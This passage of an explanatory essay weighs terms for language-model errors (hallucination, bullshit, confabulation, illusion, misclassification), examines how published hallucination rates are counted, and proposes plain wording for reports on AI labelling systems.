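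That disagreement has a long history, part of which supports the word's defenders. According to *Hallucinations and related concepts* (Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves, 2015), the French psychiatrist Esquirol, who introduced the term to psychiatry, attributed hallucinations to memory and imagination working involuntarily, not to errors of the senses. This is a fair description of a model that writes a non-existent SNOMED CT code from what it picked up in training. But Esquirol also required the patient to be convinced of perceiving something, and we have no reason to think that the model is.

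Some critics believe the metaphor does harm. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article by philosophers, warns that the metaphor encourages people to see chatbots as persons and to blame the program instead of those who built or used it. In *Just noise in the neurons*, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2025) similarly argues that describing a wrong answer as a symptom invites people to excuse it, as criminal law excuses those whose illness kept them from knowing what they were doing.

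Courts have still assigned responsibility for errors that people call hallucinations. In June 2026 Willison quoted Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on a German ruling that holds Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries.

### "Bullshit"

The Scientific American article recommends "bullshit" instead of "hallucination", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, his eyesight, which normally shows him the world as it is, has failed. But the article argues that a chatbot never tries to represent the world, and that it is bullshitting even when it is right, because it produces humanlike text in the same way whether the result is true or false.

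The word "bullshit" is useless for scoring if it covers both the right path for coffee tables and the wrong path for desks, because an evaluator needs another word to tell them apart. It also attributes a human attitude, not caring, to the model, much as "hallucination" implies that the model sees things. And the argument fits a chatbot that answers from memory better than a system that looks something up first. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 could already search the web while it reasoned.

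Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives a more careful version. She says a model bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether its answer is true, and that suitable guardrails can prevent this. By that standard, the invented coffee-table path is not bullshit, because Turnbull's prompt did not seek a fact. An invented SNOMED CT code is bullshit unless the system looks it up before returning it.

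### "Confabulation"

Some doctors prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". It is the psychiatric term for producing false details without recognising that they are false. People with dementia, for instance, may fill a gap in their memory with a plausible story and believe it. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that the term fits language models better, because the models build an account from learned patterns and don't perceive anything. They concede that "confabulation" is less widely known and less evocative.

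de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about text but find "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognition. OpenAI's transcription software Whisper sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, and it does so more often when the recording contains silence or unclear speech. Here the software does at least have a sound signal to misinterpret. They also exclude one common kind of error from confabulation: a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is simply misinformed.

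Pantsar and Fabry also reject the metaphor of confabulation. They argue that confabulating about the past requires having a past to misremember, and that a chatbot has none. Smith and colleagues say they don't want to make the models seem human, but they compare the models to the left half of a brain working without the right, so their term seems to have misleading associations too.

A more practical problem is that AI researchers already use "confabulation" in two nearly contradictory senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so they may change when someone asks the identical question again. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right protein mutation and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that persist however the question is reworded,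 and they call an error a "semantic illusion" if some rewording produces the right answer. They would therefore probably classify the sotorasib error as a semantic illusion.

### A word for every mistake

Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to check online information, objects less to the metaphor than to how widely people apply it. He calls the term "nearly worthless" in a passage that Willison quoted in September 2025. He writes that it first described invented claims with no basis in any known source, and that people then extended it to any error or imperfect summary. In his example, Google's AI search sometimes gave the wrong answer about a photograph because it had accurately summarised web pages that were wrong, and he does not count those answers as hallucinations.

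Caulfield's narrow sense of hallucination works well for codes. A nine-digit number that belongs to no coding system counts as a hallucination because it has no source, but *Furniture / Office Furniture / Desks* does not, because it is a real category in the wrong place. Neither does the invented coffee-table path, because a reader could infer something like it from the six samples in the prompt. The test is harder to apply to general knowledge, since few people can search a model's training data for the basis of a claim.

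His history is slightly oversimplified, however, because the wider use of the term is older than ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues trace the term in language research to a 2019 paper on machine translation, where it did mean output unrelated to the source. But in 2020 Maynez and colleagues were already counting every unsupported detail as a hallucination, even if it was true.

Willison ran into the same difficulty. In December 2024 Google's AI overview described a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* that did not exist, based on a website where fans invent films. He called this a hallucination, and readers objected that the model had done its job of summarising the pages it received. He accepted the point about the model but still applied the word to the overview system as a whole, because it had made false statements about the world. By the same reasoning, the library system that turned "Portugal"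 into "Port wine" hallucinated even though its language model didn't.

### If everything is a hallucination

At the other extreme, some people say that everything a language model writes is a hallucination, and that some of it happens to be useful. *Please* (2026), a blog post against the claim that modern models rarely hallucinate, comes close to this view when it describes making things up as the "core logic" of systems that have patterns instead of facts. The best argument for the view is that a model produces wrong answers the same way it produces right ones, by picking likely tokens.

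von Csefalvay describes the process in much the same way and draws the opposite conclusion. If a false answer involves no special process, it needs no special name, and we can call it wrong, as we would if a conventional classifier had returned it. This is the more useful conclusion for anyone running a labelling system. A weather service also uses the same method for its right and wrong forecasts, but people still want to know how often it is wrong. Yet "wrong" by itself is too broad, since a shop fixes a misread query and a bad match in different ways.

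Liu and colleagues take a middle position, asking researchers to define the word because they consider it too entrenched to ban or replace. They also want to exclude some errors, including those of a model that is unsure but has learned to sound confident. Their own definition probably does not exclude these, because it counts any false claim that a user can observe, including a wrong guess stated confidently. Kalai and colleagues also regard such guessing as a main cause of hallucinations. A stated definition is still much better than none, because it lets readers notice such conflicts.

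### Seeing what isn't there and misreading what is

Psychiatrists call misperceiving something real an illusion rather than a hallucination. *Hallucinations* (1908), an article in the journal *The Hospital*, gives the example that someone who sees a black object go past in an empty street has a hallucination, while someone who takes a piece of black cloth for a dog has an illusion. Illusions can also involve hearing. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* retells a case from the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers in which a patient, asked for his "curriculum vitae", insisted that the doctor had said "periculum vitae", a threat to life.

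A misclassification looks a lot like an illusion, because the model mistakes something real, such as a search for a coffee table, for something else, such as a search for a desk. An invented code looks more like a hallucination, because the model reports an entry that doesn't exist in the coding system. A category that the model invents on request is neither. Under one definition that Telles-Correia and colleagues cite, a person cannot control a hallucination at will, so picturing a dog when asked to doesn't count.

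Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, draw this parallel for software that improves medical scans. They call it a hallucination when the software adds a realistic abnormality that the patient doesn't have. When it replaces a real lesion with normal tissue, they call it an illusion, because the software has misinterpreted something instead of fabricating it. They suggest "delusion" for implausible additions such as an extra organ. Other researchers in their field count missing lesions as hallucinations, so the distinction isn't settled.

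The parallel is less clear with output C, where the model is given the whole list and returns *Furniture / Living Room / Tables / Coffee* as an entry on it. One could call this a hallucination, because the entry isn't there, but one could equally call it an illusion, a misreading of the similar path for coffee tables that the list does contain. The answer depends on whether we compare the output with that one entry or with the whole list. Clinicians face a similar problem, and *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* notes that they may mistake some illusions for hallucinations. The distinction helps in thinking about the errors, but "misclassification" is a better name than "illusion" for a report, especially now that Kim and colleagues use "illusion" for something else.

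### When invention is the method

von Csefalvay traces the use of "hallucination" in AI to *Hallucinating Faces*, a paper that Baker and Kanade published in 2000 about enlarging small pictures of faces. Ordinary enlargement calculates each new pixel from the pixels around it. In bicubic interpolation, for example, the value at a point $(x, y)$ between four neighbouring pixels is

$$v = \sum_{m=0}^{3} \sum_{n=0}^{3} c_{mn}\, x^m y^n.$$

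Here $x$ and $y$ run from 0 to 1, and the software computes the 16 coefficients $c_{mn}$ from the surrounding pixels. This gives a smoother picture but no new detail. Software that has learned from other faces is designed to make up detail that the small picture lacks, such as the edge of an eyelid.

Turnbull's method is similar, since the model adds detail that the shopper's three words lack, and the title *Don't classify. Hallucinate!* uses the word in this approving sense. The Hacker News reader who mocked the method took the word in its disapproving sense, in which a hallucination is by definition a failure. Willison kept Turnbull's title, but in his own summary he wrote that the model "imagined" the tags. The title would probably have caused less argument if it had used that word.

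An invented detail can be useful in one setting and false in another. An enlarged face may be fine for a family album, but police who treated it as a record of a suspect would be relying on made-up features. In May 2026 *The New York Times* corrected an article that attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. According to the editors' note, which Willison quotes, the remark was an AI-generated summary of his views that the tool had presented as a quotation. It might have been acceptable as a summary, but as a quotation it was a false claim about his exact words.

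A model's invention can also become true if someone changes the product or the list to match it. Adrian Holovaty, whose company Soundslice offers a scanner for sheet music, found that ChatGPT was telling people to use it for guitar music typed out as plain text. The scanner couldn't read that, so he added the feature. Steve Yegge went further with Beads, a tool for AI coding agents. He watched which commands the agents tried and kept adding them until nearly every guess worked. Similarly, if a furniture shop's model keeps writing "Sofas" and the list only has "Couches", the shop could add "Sofas" as an alternative name.

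### What a published rate counts

The disapproving sense appears in published statistics. In April 2025 OpenAI reported hallucination rates for three models, all since superseded, on PersonQA, its own set of questions about publicly available facts. Willison reproduces the figures, which appear here as percentages. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Remainder | Hallucinations as a share of the first two columns |
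|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI explained the rate only as "how often the model hallucinated". Most likely, every wrong answer counts as a hallucination and the remainder is questions the model declined to answer. But OpenAI also said that the test measures accuracy on attempted answers, in which case the remainder can't be unanswered questions and may be wrong answers that didn't count as hallucinations.

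On the more likely reading, o3's rate is about double o1's partly because o3 attempted far more questions. Among attempted answers the gap is smaller, at 36% for o3 and 25% for o1. OpenAI pointed out that o3 made more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. Willison doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it received.

Other publications count different things as hallucination. One way to compare them is to ask whether they would count a wrong answer that is on the list, such as classifying "brown coffee table" under the listed path for desks.

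| Source | What counts as a hallucination | Does the path for desks count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's PersonQA | apparently any wrong answer | Yes |
| Born and colleagues | a code that the official release does not contain | No, because the path exists |
| *Hatevolution* | an answer that does not follow the prompt's instruction | No, if the prompt asked for a listed path |
| Hintsanen's test without context | any answer other than an abstention | Yes, and so does the right path |
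| Xia and colleagues | a realistic abnormality that the software adds | No, a misreading is an "illusion" |

Even a narrow definition doesn't guarantee a narrow measurement. Xia and colleagues describe a "hallucination index" for medical images, which uses a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

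Here $P$ is the distribution of values in the AI-generated image, with probabilities $p_i$, and $Q$ is the distribution in a correct reference image with added noise, with probabilities $q_i$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ doesn't change the index so, leaving the noise aside, it is the same whether the software adds a lesion to a healthy scan or removes that lesion from a diseased one. Only the addition is a hallucination by Xia and colleagues' definition, and they acknowledge that the index mainly captures statistical differences.

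### Wording for a report

A report on a labelling system can avoid most of these problems by stating what happened, as the examples in the table do.

| What happened | Term | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's exact wording is not on the list. | off-list label | The model wrote *Furniture / Living Room / Tables / Coffee*, an off-list label that describes the search correctly. |
| The model took the input for the wrong kind of thing. | misclassification | The model misclassified a search for a coffee table as a search for a desk. |
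| The mapping step replaced a sound label with the wrong entry. | mapping error | The model wrote "Portugal", and the mapping step replaced it with "Port wine". |
| The model gave a code that does not exist in the system it was told to use. | invented code | The model gave an invented code for pneumonia. |
| The system chose an entry although none fits. | wrong label for a no-category input | The list has no entry for soup, and the system returned food canisters. |

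When a label is both off-list and a misclassification, the report should use both terms. *Outdoor / Garden Sheds* would be both for a coffee table if the shop had no such category. The report should also mention retired codes and codes from another system separately, since they are not made up.

Writers can still use "hallucination" if they define it alongside. A hospital might write, "We call a code a hallucination if the March 2025 US release of SNOMED CT does not contain it." Readers then know that the rate leaves out real codes for conditions the patient doesn't have, and they can look for those under another heading. Writers can also avoid the word. Xia and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices with AI never mentions hallucination. The guidance discusses erroneous outputs and recommends ordinary measures of performance.

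One objection is that this vocabulary is for specialists. A shop manager has heard of hallucinations but not of mapping errors, and may stop reading at the table. Smith and colleagues themselves list familiarity as an advantage of "hallucination". In an article for the public, United Nations University keeps the word but puts it in quotation marks and explains that it means a prediction error, not a psychotic break.

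The objection is a good reason to use the familiar word in a title or an introduction, where it helps people find the report, but a weaker reason to use it for the results. The manager wouldn't learn much from "prediction error", and the term isn't quite accurate either, because a false sentence can be a good prediction of what people usually write. Everyday English has clearer options, such as "wrong category" and "made-up code". Willison introduces his collection of posts about hallucinations with the plain sentence "LLMs sometimes just make things up!"

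Even "made up" would mislead the furniture shop's manager. In the worked example, 114 of 1,000 searches ended in a wrong category, but all of those categories were real. The manager could instead read: "About 11 in 100 searches led to the wrong category, most often because the model misunderstood the search."
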